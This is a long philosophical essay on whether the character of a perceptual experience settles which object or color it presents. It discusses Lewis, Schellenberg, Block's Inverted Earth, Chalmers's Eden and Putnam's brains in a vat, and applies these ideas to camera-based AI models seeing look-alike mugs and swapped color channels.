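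Tye pairs this case with a hallucination. A yellow cube is in front of you, and light from it reaches your retinas, but a neuroscientist blocks the signals before they get to the optic nerve. She stimulates your visual cortex with probes, and you have the experience that the cube would have given you.

Speaks (2023), in *Verbal disputes about the content of experience*, quotes a case from Soteriou. A subject sees a red, round object that is on her left but appears to be straight ahead. Someone puts a matching object straight ahead, and it appears to be on her right. They then put a third on her right, too far over for her to see. Now there is a red, round object everywhere she seems to see one, but she is misperceiving both objects she sees. Soteriou takes this to show that her experience isn't veridical, and that a content requiring only red, round things in certain places must leave something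 out.

Alan Millar draws the opposite conclusion from almost the same setup. In his example, Tom looks through a hatch at a mirror whose edges he can't see. The mirror shows him a cup, and behind the mirror is another cup in a scene that would look just the same to him. Millar says that Tom's experience is veridical, because it seems to him that there is a cup of a certain kind in front of him, and there is.

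Martin's example shows why both verdicts are tempting. You look through a rose-tinted prism at a pink candle straight ahead and a white candle to its right. You see the white candle, but it looks pink and straight ahead. Someone then removes the tint from the light, so that it looks as if a white candle is straight ahead. Your experience is now less accurate about the scene, because the candle straight ahead is pink. But it is more accurate about the candle you see, because it is now wrong only about where that candle is. Making the second assessment requires considering which candle you are seeing.

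Martin doesn't think this is conclusive, and he offers Davies a reply. When we say that an experience is wrong about the white candle, we may be relying on our knowledge of what caused the experience, which isn't part of how things seem to the viewer. The reply is consistent, but it requires Davies to say that the content of an experience can be entirely accurate even when the only thing the person sees has a different color and location from those it appears to have.

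### Lewis's dependence condition

In *Veridical Hallucination and Prosthetic Vision*, Lewis (1980) asks what seeing has that a veridical hallucination lacks. He starts with the proposal that a person sees if and only if the scene before her eyes causes a visual experience that matches it. An experience matches the scene to the extent that its content is correct, and its content is roughly that of the belief it tends to produce. On this proposal, the man in Grice's clock example doesn't see the clock, because the clock doesn't cause anything in his experience. But Lewis found cases in which the scene does cause a matching experience and the person still doesn't see.

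In one case, a wizard in front of you casts a spell that makes you hallucinate at random, and by chance your hallucination matches the scene before you. In another, a blind man has electrodes in his brain that give him the experience of seeing a certain kind of landscape whenever a light meter on his head detects enough light. He happens to be facing that kind of landscape, and it is bright enough to switch the electrodes on.

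Requiring the normal causal process, in which light enters the eye and signals travel up the optic nerve, would exclude these cases. Lewis rejects this requirement because it would also exclude people who see by unusual means. He thinks blind people would see if a prosthetic eye, made of a small television camera, a computer and electrodes in the brain, gave them experiences that matched whatever was in front of them. He also denies that seeing requires the process to work often. A loose wire might let a prosthetic eye work for only a moment, and the person would see for that moment. Someone could in principle have hallucinations that matched the scene by luck for years without seeing anything.

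His answer is that seeing requires counterfactual dependence, meaning that if the scene had been different, the experience would have been different in a corresponding way. If the man with the light meter had been facing an equally bright street, he would still have had an experience of the landscape, so his experience matches the scene only by luck. When a person sees, a wide range of other scenes would also have caused matching experiences, so she can tell those scenes apart.

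The pattern doesn't have to be perfect. You can see your desk now even if a laser shining into your eyes would have blinded you instantly. Lewis also imagines a man who can't stand the sight of Martians and has had himself hypnotized so that any Martian looks to him like a black cat. He sees well when there are no Martians around.

Lewis himself raised a harder case for his condition, and *Censored Vision* takes it up. Your eyes are working normally, and the scene in front of you causes a matching experience in the usual way. But a censor would give you exactly the same experience if the scene were any different. The censor never has to act, yet your experience no longer depends on the scene, so by Lewis's condition you don't see. Many people will find this hard to accept, since everything that actually happens between the scene and your brain is the same as in ordinary sight.

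Lewis says that he is analyzing seeing in general, not seeing a particular thing. He allows that two scenes can cause the same experience if they differ only in some invisible respect, because the experience would match both equally well. Swapping one cup for its double changes the scene only in this way. Kim therefore meets Lewis's condition with either cup, and the condition doesn't determine which one she sees. Presumably, the causal connection that Grice described determines that.

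### General content and Searle's causal clause

Davies and Colin McGinn hold that an experience represents only that something of a certain kind is in a certain place. Its content has the form (∃x)Px, which means "there is an x that has the property P." For Kim, P might be the property of being a white cup about two feet away. Either cup meets that condition, as either red mug did. The hallucination has the same content, which neatly explains why hallucinating a cup is like seeing one.

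Davies and McGinn accept that Kim can then think "that cup is white" about one cup in particular. They say that her experience can prompt and justify this thought without having a content of the same form. Schellenberg objects that if her perception of a black pen on a desk represented only that some black pen was on some desk, it wouldn't carry the information she needs to know that this pen is there.

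General contents can also be too easy to satisfy. Suppose you hallucinate a green lime, and there happens to be a lime just like it on another continent. The general content that there is such a lime is true, but your experience is plainly inaccurate. Speaks suggests that defenders of general content should require the content to be true of the subject's immediate surroundings. This solves the problem of the distant lime but not that of the yellow cube behind the mirror, because the cube is exactly where the experience places it.

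John Searle tried to handle such cases by adding a causal clause to the content of the experience, which is then roughly that there is a yellow cube there and that it is causing this very experience. The cube behind the mirror isn't causing your experience, and the cube that is causing it is white and somewhere else, so the experience is inaccurate. The man in Grice's example also has an inaccurate experience, because the clock isn't causing it. De Sá Pereira claims that a general content with a causal condition, of a kind he attributes to David Chalmers, would still be accurate in Tye's cases. This seems to be a mistake, since the yellow cube doesn't cause the experience in either case.

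A more serious objection is that experience doesn't seem to present its own causes. Searle and Susanna Siegel think it does seem to a perceiver that she is related to the things she sees. Chalmers argues that, at least for colors, the perceiver may learn this by introspection rather than have it as part of the perceptual experience. Schellenberg adds that if the cause showed up in the character of the experience, seeing one cup should feel different from seeing its double, and it doesn't.

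Searle's clause also complicates the claim that character determines content. The words "this very experience" refer to one experience on Monday and another on Tuesday, so the two contents differ even though they follow the same pattern. The shared character could determine that pattern, but not which cup meets the condition, because that depends on what is causing each experience.

### Content with a place for an object

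Tye proposed that the content of a perceptual experience includes the perceived object, if there is one. When you see a cup, the content is an ordered pair of the cup and the properties it appears to have, written ⟨o, P⟩. When you hallucinate a cup, the content is ⟨__, P⟩, with an empty slot where the object would go. Perception and hallucination share this schema, and whatever object causes the experience in the right way fills the slot.

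This view gives the intuitive verdict that the experience in the mirror case is inaccurate, because the white cube fills the slot and is neither yellow nor straight ahead. Hallucinations are harder for the view. People can apparently hallucinate colors that nothing has, such as a supersaturated red, and the content would then have to include a property with no instances. Schellenberg doubts that anyone can be sensorily aware of such a property and doesn't want to assume that such properties exist. According to de Sá Pereira, Tye later gave up gappy contents because he decided that a pair with a gap in it isn't a proposition.

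Schellenberg keeps the gap but puts it somewhere else. She builds contents out of modes of presentation, which are the specific ways in which a person perceives an object or a property. In her later work, these come from perceptual capacities, whose function is to single out particular things of a certain kind. Kim uses the same capacities in all three experiences, and the contents are:

- original cup: ⟨MOP(cup₁), MOP(white₁)⟩
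- replacement: ⟨MOP(cup₂), MOP(white₂)⟩
- hallucination: ⟨MOP(__), MOP(__)⟩

MOP stands for "mode of presentation," and white₁ and white₂ are the whiteness of cup₁ and the whiteness of cup₂, which Schellenberg also treats as particular things. A capacity works like a function that takes an object and returns a content. Different objects always give different contents, so if cup₁ ≠ cup₂, then MOP(cup₁) ≠ MOP(cup₂). When Kim hallucinates, she uses the capacity but there is nothing for it to single out.

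On this view, using the same capacities through the same sense, such as sight, gives experiences the same character, whatever object is there. Experiences with the same character therefore share a type of content, but their specific content depends on the object. Schellenberg can accept every premise of the argument about Kim's cups and still explain why Kim's hallucination seems to be of a particular cup. The explanation depends on the claim that perceiving is fundamentally a matter of singling out particular things. Someone who thinks perception mainly registers which features are where has little reason to accept that claim.

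De Sá Pereira objects that a mode of presentation that depends on an object can't exist without one. He compares hallucinating to saying "that" while pointing at nothing, and concludes that a hallucination has no content. He thinks it resembles a perception because both have the property of representing particular things, but it isn't obvious how a hallucination could have that property if it represents nothing. Still, the consequence of his view for Kim is that character can't settle content, because a state without content can have the same character as one with it.

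Chalmers and Siegel allow a single experience to have more than one content. For Chalmers, one content corresponds to the character of the experience and is the same for both of Kim's cups, and another includes the cup she is seeing. De Sá Pereira calls this ad hoc because he sees no independent reason to add another layer of content. But the first content explains what Kim's experiences have in common, and the second explains how an experience can be wrong about a particular cup even though it fits a different one. Pluralists can then say that character settles only the first kind of content.

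### Whether the experiences share a character

All of these proposals assume that Kim's experiences have the same character. Some naive realists, including Campbell, deny this because they count the object seen as part of what the experience is like. In one of Campbell's arguments, a viewer thinks "that woman is running" and "that woman is jumping," and infers that the woman is running and jumping. Campbell says the viewer can recognize that the inference is valid only if her experience makes it apparent that the same woman is doing both. Schellenberg replies that the runner and the jumper might be identical twins. Campbell would then have to say that the viewer's experience made the difference between them apparent, even if the viewer never noticed there were two women.

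Martin takes a more careful position, using the example of two rubber ducks, Huey and Dewey, from the same production line. He distinguishes an experience's phenomenal character, which other experiences can share, from its phenomenal nature, which belongs to that one event and includes the particular thing it presents. Seeing Huey and seeing Dewey have the same phenomenal character, because both present a yellow, duck-shaped object, but differ in phenomenal nature, because they present different ducks. Martin uses this distinction to argue against Davies that when we ask whether two experiences are alike, we set aside which particular things they involve, so finding them alike doesn't show that no particular thing was part of either.

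Gomes and French, in *How Naïve Realism Can Explain Both the Particularity and the Generality of Experience*, adapt this distinction to naive realism. They describe phenomenal character as the "qualitative shadow" of phenomenal nature. On their view, seeing a red apple has the character it does because the viewer is in contact with the apple and its redness. Seeing a second apple that looks the same would have the same character, so they don't have to say merely that the viewer can't tell the two experiences apart.

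Gomes and French think that a hallucination of an apple, by contrast, can't have this character, because no experience can have it without presenting some real object of the right kind. This commits them either to disjunctivism, the view that a perception and a matching hallucination have no basic element in common, or to denying that hallucinations have any character at all. Martin has defended a disjunctivist account in other work. He holds that what such a hallucination is like consists only in the subject's inability to tell it apart from the perception by introspection.

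Schellenberg's main objection is that phenomenal natures would make experiences differ in ways that nobody could detect even in principle. With better eyesight a person could notice a slight difference in shade, but no improvement would help her tell Huey from Dewey by sight. Gomes and French ask why every difference in what experiences are like should be detectable. One possible reason is that nothing about a person's conscious life could be hidden from her. In reply, they cite Timothy Williamson's argument that we are not always in a position to know our own mental states. They also deny that their view makes any aspect of experience impossible to know by introspection.

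Mehta (2014), in *The limited role of particulars in phenomenal experience*, gives a different argument against including particular objects in phenomenal character. He first considers Tweedledum and Tweedledee, who look the same, but accepts that his opponents can say the two experiences share a type of character. He also expects them to answer cases of matching hallucinations by saying that a hallucinating person is in a bad position to judge. He therefore uses two perfectly successful perceptions of one thing. You see a glass of Bordeaux, and then, while you are looking away, a friend spills it in your lap. If the wine itself were part of the character of both experiences, they would have to be alike in some respect, but seeing red wine in a glass is nothing like feeling it spread across your lap.

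Mehta concludes that only properties are part of phenomenal character. A particular object can be part of an experience without being part of what the experience is like. On his account, seeing Tweedledum and seeing Tweedledee are different experiences with the same character, and a perfectly matching hallucination could have that character too. This is a strong defense of the premise that Kim's experiences match, but it relies on the judgment that seeing and feeling the wine have nothing in common. Someone might reply that in both cases the wine seems to exist independently of the perceiver.

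Beck (2019), in *Two Conceptions of Phenomenology*, thinks the two sides have reached an impasse because "what it is like" is ambiguous. In his example, Alice sees a blue ball called Bounce and later an identical ball called Roll. We could describe what her first experience is like by saying that things appear roundish and bluish to her, or by saying that Bounce appears roundish and bluish to her. On what Beck calls the narrow conception, only the first kind of description counts, so what it is like for Alice to see Bounce is the same as what it is like to see Roll. On the broad conception, both kinds count, so what the two experiences are like differs.

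Beck recommends keeping both conceptions. The narrow one fits the idea that people can tell by introspection whether their experiences differ, and the broad one fits the idea that an experience gives a person a view of particular things. He also cites research on taste, smell, loudness and color showing that similarities in how things appear correlate well with similarities in brain states and poorly with similarities in the things perceived. This supports the claim that things can appear the same way when the object changes or is missing, but it doesn't settle whether "what it is like" should also cover which object is appearing.

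### Whether the dispute is verbal

Speaks suspects that the dispute about content is largely verbal too. He borrows a test from Chalmers: stop using the disputed term and see whether the two sides still disagree. Suppose you see a lime. One relation connects your experience to the claim that this particular lime is green, and another connects it to the claim that something is green. Both sides can understand these relations and agree that your experience stands in each. If they disagree only about which relation to call "content," it is hard to see what substantive disagreement remains.

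Soteriou and Millar also seem to disagree about whether an experience is accurate when the subject misperceives one object but a different object fits the experience. Speaks thinks this disagreement is verbal too, and compares it to an argument about whether a hot dog is a sandwich. People understand the word "sandwich" perfectly well, but their understanding doesn't settle every case. Similarly, Tom's experience in Millar's example is accurate in one way and inaccurate in another, and once both sides agree on that, they seem to have nothing left to dispute.

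He gives the same diagnosis of the dispute over whether experiences of two look-alike limes have the same phenomenal character. The experiences feel the same to the subject, but each presents a different lime, and he doubts that our ordinary idea of what an experience is like determines which of these facts matters. He admits that his case is weaker here. One reason to resist it is that, if the object made a difference, experiences of a dog and of an indistinguishable robot dog would have to differ greatly in character, which seems hard to reconcile with the ordinary idea.

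Speaks exempts Schellenberg's argument, which appeals to perceptual capacities, because it doesn't depend on claims about accuracy or character. He also leaves open whether one of the two relations is more fundamental, which could depend on how experiences come to represent objects and properties.

His argument seems persuasive about the word "content," but it doesn't make the question of reference merely verbal. Everyone can agree that Kim sees the original cup and then its replacement, that Tom sees the cup in the mirror, and that what the experiences have in common doesn't determine which cup is seen. Davies leaves the cup out of the content and Schellenberg includes it, but both rely on something outside the shared character to identify the cup.

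### The mug and its replacement

A model's camera picks up a red mug on a desk on Monday and an identical replacement on Tuesday. The report "I see a red mug" is correct on both days because it is general and would be true of either mug. If the model outputs "that mug is red", and its words refer to what its camera is picking up, the sentence is about the original on Monday and the replacement on Tuesday, but a reader can't tell which from the words alone.

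The difference matters when a user asks about identity. Suppose someone swaps the mugs between two questions in one conversation. The user then asks whether this is the same mug as before, and the model answers that it is. Martin has a similar example in which a person stares at a blue paper cross at the front of a thick stack, and each cross dissolves too gradually for her to notice. She has a blue cross in front of her the whole time, but not the single lasting one she seems to see. In both cases, nobody can identify the mistake without counting the objects. Gareth Evans went further and held that a person who doesn't notice one object replacing another has no thought about a particular object at all.

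An AI counterpart to Grice's clock would be a state planted in a model while a real red mug sits on the desk. With the camera unplugged, the model outputs "I see a red mug," but the mug did not cause the output. Removing the mug would not change the output, so the model's state also fails Lewis's test. With a live camera, the state would pass if it varied in the right way across many different scenes. Lewis was writing about conscious sight, but an experimenter can check for this kind of dependence without assuming that the model has experiences.

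Such a check would not distinguish the original mug from its replacement, because exchanging them leaves the picture the same. Moving them one at a time would distinguish them, because on Tuesday moving the replacement would change the model's state and moving the original, now in a cupboard, would not. That is good evidence that the state depends on the replacement. It isn't quite enough to show that the state is about the replacement, because switching off a lamp that lit only that mug would also change the state, as with Grice's torches.

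## Experiences that match but present different properties

Even if Kim's experiences didn't determine which of the two matching cups she was seeing, they may have determined which properties each cup seemed to have. The best-known challenge to this weaker claim is a thought experiment about a planet where all the colors are swapped.

### Inverted Earth

*Inverted Earth* (Block 1990) describes a planet where everything has the complementary color of its counterpart on Earth. The sky is yellow, the grass is red and the fire hydrants are green, although snow is still white and coal is still black. The inhabitants' color words are swapped too, so they use "blue" for yellow and "red" for green. A local who says "The sky is blue" is telling the truth in the local language.

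The story then goes as follows:

1. Scientists knock a woman out. They put lenses in her eyes that turn each color into its complement, and they change the pigments in her skin so that her own body won't look strange to her.
2. They take her to Inverted Earth and leave her there in place of her counterpart.
3. She wakes up under a yellow sky. The lenses cancel the difference, so her eyes and brain respond just as they did to the sky at home. She notices nothing and says, "The sky is blue."
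4. She is still speaking the English she learned on Earth, so what she says is false.
5. She stays for 50 years, living under yellow skies among people who use "blue" for yellow. Block thinks that these surroundings eventually win out, and that her word "blue" and the state behind it come to be about yellow. What she says is now true.

Block supports the last step with an analogy that he credits to Martin Davies. If you could recognize Margaret Thatcher and then moved to a planet with a double of her, you would at first be wrong to call the double "Margaret Thatcher." After enough years of seeing and discussing the double, you would be talking about the double when you used the name. The same reasoning applies in the Twin Earth case, which involves a liquid, and in the traveler's case, which involves a color, since yellow things now reliably produce the state in the traveler that blue things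 used to produce.

The traveler's words and her brain's responses have stayed the same. If her experience has also stayed the same, its character doesn't determine which color it presents.

Philosophers had long discussed a simpler case. John Locke imagined that a violet might look to one person the way a marigold looks to another, though both call the violet "blue." People often imagine someone whose color experiences switch overnight, and who then relearns the color words and forgets how things used to look. But perhaps her experiences switch back as she forgets. Block's story avoids this doubt because nothing inside the traveler switches and she has nothing to forget.

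Human color vision causes a problem for the story because it is asymmetric. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia*, the most vivid yellows are lighter than the most vivid blues, and people can distinguish more shades between blue and red than between green and yellow. Dark yellow also looks brown, while dark blue still looks blue. A traveler wearing real lenses would therefore probably notice the change. Block replies that there could be creatures much like us whose color vision lacked these asymmetries, and that a theory of experience should apply to them too. This seems a fair answer, though it makes the case more remote from anything that could happen to a human.

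### What happens to the traveler's experience

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that three popular claims can't all be true:

- What an experience represents depends partly on things outside the subject.
- The character of an experience consists in what it represents. (This is representationalism.)
- The character of an experience depends only on what is inside the subject.

If an experience's character consists in what it represents, and what it represents depends on things outside the subject, then its character does too. Block rejects representationalism because he thinks the traveler's experience keeps its character while its content changes.

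Gilbert Harman, who invented Inverted Earth in 1982, used it to argue for the opposite verdict. He thought the sky would look orange to a person who had fully adapted to life there, even though her brain would be in the same state as that of someone looking at a blue sky on Earth. This is a form of phenomenal externalism, the view that what an experience is like depends partly on things outside the subject. Bartlett, in *On the correct treatment of Inverted Earth*, calls Harman's version the causal covariation theory, because it holds that an experience's character depends on which features of the environment normally cause it. On this theory, the traveler's sky would change from blue to yellow at some point in her stay without her ever noticing.

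Michael Tye and William Lycan both defended this possibility by appealing to memory. If the content of the traveler's memories also depends on her surroundings, she will come to remember Earth's sky as yellow and find no contrast between the sky she remembers and the one she sees. Block objected that this assumes externalism about what memories are like, which is part of what he disputes.

Bartlett agrees with Block's objection and adds that the theory's defenders need a reason to think her experience changes at all, as well as an explanation of why she wouldn't notice. Most people who hear about Twin Earth can see why someone might say the twins' thoughts differ, but very few, even among externalists, find it plausible that the sky now looks yellow to a woman who would swear it looks the same as ever. Tye eventually abandoned the theory for a different reason. He couldn't say what the sky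 would look like to her partway through the change.

On the causal covariation theory, the case supports Harman only if the change in the traveler's experience makes no difference to anything she says or does. If she ever exclaimed that the colors had reversed, something in her body would have to have changed to produce the exclamation, and an internalist could say that this bodily change also changed her experience. So anyone who accepts Harman's verdict has to give up the inference from matching reports to matching character.

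Fred Dretske is also a phenomenal externalist, but he thinks the traveler's experience stays the same. For him, an experience represents what the visual system evolved to indicate, and moving to another planet doesn't change that. Her experience therefore still represents the sky as blue, and it has been wrong for 50 years. By 2000, Tye also held that the experience's character stays the same. *Inverted earth* (2009) discusses Block's reply that a creature with no evolutionary history could make the same trip.

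Dretske's verdict may also imply that the traveler's words and experience differ in content. If "blue" now means yellow when she says it, she is right to call the sky "blue", even though her experience misrepresents its color. A defender could avoid this by saying that her beliefs and words take their content from her experience, so they haven't changed either. Fiona Macpherson considers this a potentially radical break with traditional externalism. *Inverted earth* disagrees, because traditional externalists claimed only that some content depends on things outside the subject.

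Naive realists have another reason to think that an experience's character depends on the outside world, because they count the things a person sees as part of her experience. Logue and Raleigh, in *What Can the Naïve Realist Say about Total Hallucinations?*, place such views on a scale by how much of an experience's character comes from the things perceived and how much from the perceiver. A naive realist who attributes nearly all of it to the things perceived will have trouble explaining how a yellow sky could look the same as a blue one did. One who gives the perceiver a larger role can say that the lenses help determine what the experience is like.

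Block's verdict seems the most natural of these. It requires denying that experiences with the same character always present the same color.

### A condition that different colors can meet

Chalmers, in *Perception and the Fall from Eden*, agrees that character doesn't settle which physical property an experience presents, but he thinks it settles another kind of content. He calls an experience phenomenally red if it has the character that red things usually produce in us. He then argues:

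1. Some phenomenally red experiences of ordinary objects are accurate.
2. Such an experience is accurate if and only if its object has the property that the experience attributes to it.
3. Color experiences attribute nonrelational properties, which objects have regardless of who is looking at them.
4. For any accurate phenomenally red experience, there could be an inaccurate one of an object with the same nonrelational properties.
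5. So there is no single property that all possible phenomenally red experiences attribute.

The fourth premise needs the most explanation. Suppose that in some community apples normally look green, meaning that they cause the experiences grass causes in us. In odd conditions, an apple there causes a phenomenally red experience. That experience is plausibly an illusion, even though the apple is just like one that you see accurately.

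Representationalists who identify colors with physical properties can reject this premise by denying that the two experiences would have the same character. Sydney Shoemaker instead thinks that experience represents both colors and relational properties, which he calls appearance properties. In one version of his view, appearance properties are dispositions to cause certain experiences in certain perceivers. A tomato can have several of them at once, so two people with inverted experiences can both be right about it. Chalmers replies that color doesn't seem to be a relation between an object and its viewers.

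Chalmers proposes that a phenomenally red experience is accurate if the object in the relevant place has the property that normally causes such experiences in the perceiver. He calls this condition Fregean content, after Gottlob Frege, who distinguished what an expression refers to from the way it presents its referent. On Earth, the property that meets the condition is probably a way of reflecting light, but elsewhere it could be a different property. The condition itself stays the same in every environment, unlike Schellenberg's modes of presentation, which differ whenever the object does.

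This gives an attractive account of the traveler. Her experience of the sky has the same character and the same condition throughout. When she arrives, blue is still the normal cause of such experiences in her, but after long enough, yellow becomes the normal cause. The account leaves open how long this takes, as does Block's.

Brad Thompson also defends a Fregean view. He describes a creature whose color experiences represent how hot things are. *Thinking with Sensations* uses this example to argue that an experience's sensory character doesn't represent anything by itself. A Fregean can accept the example, because temperature could be the normal cause of the creature's experiences. But the example also shows that the condition requires little of the property that meets it, so the character of a phenomenally red experience might leave open whether it presents a color at all.

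Chalmers raises objections to his own proposal. Suppose Jack and Jill have matching experiences, but property X normally causes Jack's phenomenally green experiences and property Y causes Jill's. On the Fregean view, their experiences attribute different properties, yet in a sense things seem to look the same to both of them. The proposed condition also involves causes and experiences, whereas the color of a mug simply seems to be on its surface. And when a table both looks and feels flat, it seems to have one property that you detect in two ways. If sight presents whatever causes certain visual experiences and touch presents whatever causes certain tactile ones, it is only a coincidence that they present the same property.

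### Colors in Eden

To answer these objections, Chalmers asks what the world would be like if it were exactly as experience presents it. He imagines an Eden where apples have perfect redness, a simple quality that covers their surfaces and whose whole nature is apparent to anyone who sees it. He thinks that experience presents things as having such qualities, but that nothing in our world has them. Science explains color vision by the way surfaces reflect light, and perfect colors would add nothing to the explanation.

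Chalmers also gives an argument from symmetry. Suppose the same apple normally causes phenomenally red experiences in one community and phenomenally green ones in another. If both groups see its perfect color correctly, the apple is both perfectly red and perfectly green, and by the same reasoning it has every other perfect color too. If only one group is right, nothing about their eyes or brains explains why, and we have no reason to think we are in that group. He concludes that neither group is right.

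Chalmers distinguishes two standards of accuracy so that he doesn't have to say everyone is always wrong about color. A phenomenally red experience is perfectly accurate only if its object has perfect redness. It is accurate in the ordinary sense if its object has a property that plays the role perfect redness plays in Eden, mainly by normally causing such experiences. By the ordinary standard, seeing a red wall as red is still accurate, while seeing a white wall as red under red light is not. He writes that experience "presents an Edenic world, and thereby represents an ordinary world."

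Jack's and Jill's experiences both present perfect greenness, which explains why things look the same to them. In the ordinary sense, though, one experience represents X and the other Y. Perfect colors involve no causes or experiences, and sight and touch can both present perfect flatness. On this view, an experience's character determines which perfect property it presents, but no mug has that property. Which real property the experience represents still depends on the perceiver's surroundings.

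Siegel (2013), in *Are There Edenic Grounds of Perceptual Intentionality?*, doubts that perfect properties would be as transparent as Chalmers needs. A cyclist feels the slope of a road partly through the resistance of the pedals, and she could correctly feel that the road is flat at several slightly different degrees of resistance. A tired novice might feel a flat road as flat and still reasonably wonder whether it is. She would be experiencing the same flatness as before without being able to tell that it was the same. Direct acquaintance with perfect flatness should rule out this kind of ignorance.

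Siegel also argues that the two kinds of content fit badly with ordinary belief. When you see a red mug, you come to believe that it is red in the ordinary sense, but on Chalmers's view the Edenic content best reflects how the mug looks to you. People would then systematically fail to take their experience at face value, which she finds implausible. Chalmers could instead say that ordinary beliefs take on the Edenic content, but then nearly all beliefs about the colors of things would be false.

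### Whether character represents anything

David Papineau goes further than Block in *The Metaphysics of Sensory Experience* (2021), arguing that the conscious character of an experience doesn't represent anything by itself. *Truth and Content in Sensory Experience* (Mendelovici 2023) explains this view using Papineau's comparison to marks on paper. The same marks could have meant something else, or nothing, and an experience with the same character could likewise have had other truth conditions, or none. Papineau's main argument is that having an experience is a concrete event with causes and effects, whereas representing something involves a relation to abstract things such as propositions, and facts about such relations can't cause anything.

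Papineau thinks experience has parts that seem like objects and properties, which he calls quasi-objects and quasi-properties, but that these are only features of the experience. In his view, the experience has truth conditions because these features correlate with conditions in the person's environment. Loar holds that experience is directed at the world but needs the environment to give it a referent, and Papineau argues that this view is hardly different from his own.

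*Thinking with Sensations* supports a similar claim about sensory character with an example. When you walk into a dark room, your eyes adjust until you can make out the furniture, but the room doesn't seem to get brighter. If someone turns up the light slightly instead, you might see the furniture in exactly the same detail, but the room does seem brighter. A drawing of what you saw would be the same in both cases. On this account, sensations work somewhat like words, which help us think about things without having their meanings built in. An opponent could reply that seeming to get brighter is part of what the experience is like, so the two experiences don't fully match.

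Mendelovici agrees with Papineau that experience isn't a relation to things outside the mind and that its character doesn't usually determine truth conditions. But she thinks he overlooks another sense of "represent," in which to represent something is to have it in mind. When things look a certain way to a person, she has quasi-objects and quasi-properties in mind, so her experience does represent them in this sense.

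She then argues that correlations can't be what makes an experience true. A brain in a vat that worried it was a brain in a vat wouldn't be reassured to learn that its experiences correlate very reliably with a computer's states, because it wants to know whether the world is the way it appears. She also thinks correlations are unnecessary. A person who came into existence by chance a moment ago would have no history of correlations, but could still wonder whether things are as they look.

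These cases make it hard to accept that accuracy is just reliable correlation. But Mendelovici's alternative is incomplete. She compares experience to an internal movie and admits that nothing in a movie can specify how the world must correspond to it, since anything you add is "just more movie." She suggests that we might refer directly to our own experiences and build truth conditions from that, but she doesn't claim to know that this would work.

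Mendelovici also criticizes Papineau's account of introspection, on which you learn about your experience by noticing what it inclines you to believe, for example that there is something red in front of you. She points out that two people with inverted experiences in the same environment would then introspect alike. Both would report seeing something red, and neither would have any evidence about which character her experience had.

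### Two cameras with swapped channels

A digital camera stores the color of each pixel as three numbers from 0 to 255, usually for red, green and blue in that order. Suppose that camera A does this and camera B has its red and blue channels swapped. The two cameras might record these values for a patch of each mug:

| | Camera A | Camera B |
|---|---|---|
| Red mug | (200, 30, 30) | (30, 30, 200) |
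| Blue mug | (30, 30, 200) | (200, 30, 30) |

An engineer trains model A on pictures from camera A and model B on pictures from camera B, with captions that give the real colors of objects. After training, both models output "red" when a red mug is in view, although they receive different numbers. Given the triple (200, 30, 30), model A outputs "red" and model B outputs "blue".

A single unit near the start of each network can show how this might work. Call the three numbers x₁, x₂ and x₃, and suppose that the units compute:

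- Model A: 0.01x₁ − 0.005x₂ − 0.005x₃
- Model B: −0.005x₁ − 0.005x₂ + 0.01x₃

For the red mug, both units give 2 − 0.15 − 0.15 = 1.7. For the blue mug, both give −0.85. If all the units that read pixels mirror each other like this and the rest of the two networks is identical, every later value will match too. Two separately trained models probably wouldn't be exact mirror images, but they could still name the colors equally well.

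The color that the pixel values stand for therefore also depends on how the camera turns light into numbers and on what the model learned to do with them. The value 1.7 goes with red in both models, but a version of Inverted Earth gives reason to doubt that it determines the color either. In this version, camera B is connected to model A in a room where someone has repainted everything to exchange red and blue. The blue mug in this room gives (200, 30, 30), the unit gives 1.7, and the model outputs "red."

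At first, the model's output of "red" for blue is false. But suppose the people in the room use "red" for blue, and the engineer keeps training the model on their captions. These captions fit the model's outputs as well as the old ones did, so the move doesn't cause training to change the weights. If a state represents whatever normally causes it now, the model's state comes to represent blue. If its original training determines what it represents, the state still represents red.

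The example shows nothing about character. Suppose both models have experiences. If character depended on the pixel values, model B's experience of the red mug would have the same character as model A's experience of the blue mug. If it depended on the later values or on the color of the mug, the two models' experiences of the red mug could be alike. The pixels, calculations and outputs would be the same in each case, and also if neither model had any experience. Asking model B how red looks to it wouldn't help, because its captions gave only the colors of things, and it could learn to name those correctly whatever its experiences were like.

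## The view that causes and training history settle reference

Externalists can disagree about whether the model's state in the repainted room represents blue or red, but they agree that the state's connections to things outside the model determine what it represents. On their view, neither the character of a state nor the report it leads to can determine this without those connections.

If externalism is right, a model's word "mug" might refer to mugs while the internal states that produce the word refer to something else, or to nothing. The word belongs to a public language, so the model might take over its reference from people who have handled mugs, much as a child learns to talk about Napoleon from a teacher. Internal states don't belong to a public language, so it isn't obvious that a model could inherit their reference from anyone.

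### The ant and the vat

In *Brains in a vat*, Putnam (1981) describes an ant that crawls across sand and happens to leave a line that looks like a caricature of Winston Churchill. Most people would deny that the ant has drawn Churchill, because it has never seen him and didn't intend to draw anything. So looking like Churchill isn't enough to represent him. It isn't necessary either, since the printed name "Winston Churchill" represents him without looking like him.

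Adding an intention would not be enough to explain how the ant's line could stand for Churchill. To intend a line to stand for Churchill, a person must already be able to think about him, and then we need to know what makes her thought a thought about him. Putnam argues that mental images, like lines in the sand, don't represent things by resemblance alone. He imagines a planet without trees, where a passing spaceship drops a sheet of paper. Spilled paint on the sheet has formed what looks like a picture of a tree, although whoever spilled it had never heard of trees. Someone on the planet studies the sheet and forms a mental image exactly like one of Putnam's own images of a tree. Putnam thinks that this image doesn't represent a tree.

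The example is effective against the idea that an image refers to trees because of how it looks. It is less effective against Horgan and Tienson, who could say that the image still represents something with a certain shape and color. Loar could accept Putnam's verdict outright, since he holds that experience only purports to refer.

Putnam then applies the point to brains in a vat. In his version, every sentient being has always been a brain in a vat, and the machinery that feeds them experiences came about by chance. He argues roughly as follows:

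1. A speaker can refer to trees only if she has some causal connection with trees, or with things in terms of which she could describe them.
2. The brains have no such connection. They would use the word "tree" in the same way if there had never been any trees.
3. So their word "tree" doesn't refer to trees.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* calls the first premise a causal constraint on reference. It adds that even some internalists, such as Searle, appear to accept the constraint because it gives only a necessary condition.

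Putnam leaves open what the brains' word "tree" refers to. It might be trees "in the image," the electronic impulses that cause tree experiences, or the part of the program responsible for those impulses. On any of these readings, a brain that thinks "There is a tree in front of me" is usually right. By the same reasoning, the brains' word "vat" doesn't refer to real vats, so a brain that thinks "We are brains in a vat" is wrong. Putnam concludes that we can't be brains in a vat. Many philosophers doubt this last step. Thomas Nagel replied that a skeptic could still worry that she lacks the concepts to think the truth about her own situation, but this doesn't challenge Putnam's claim about reference.

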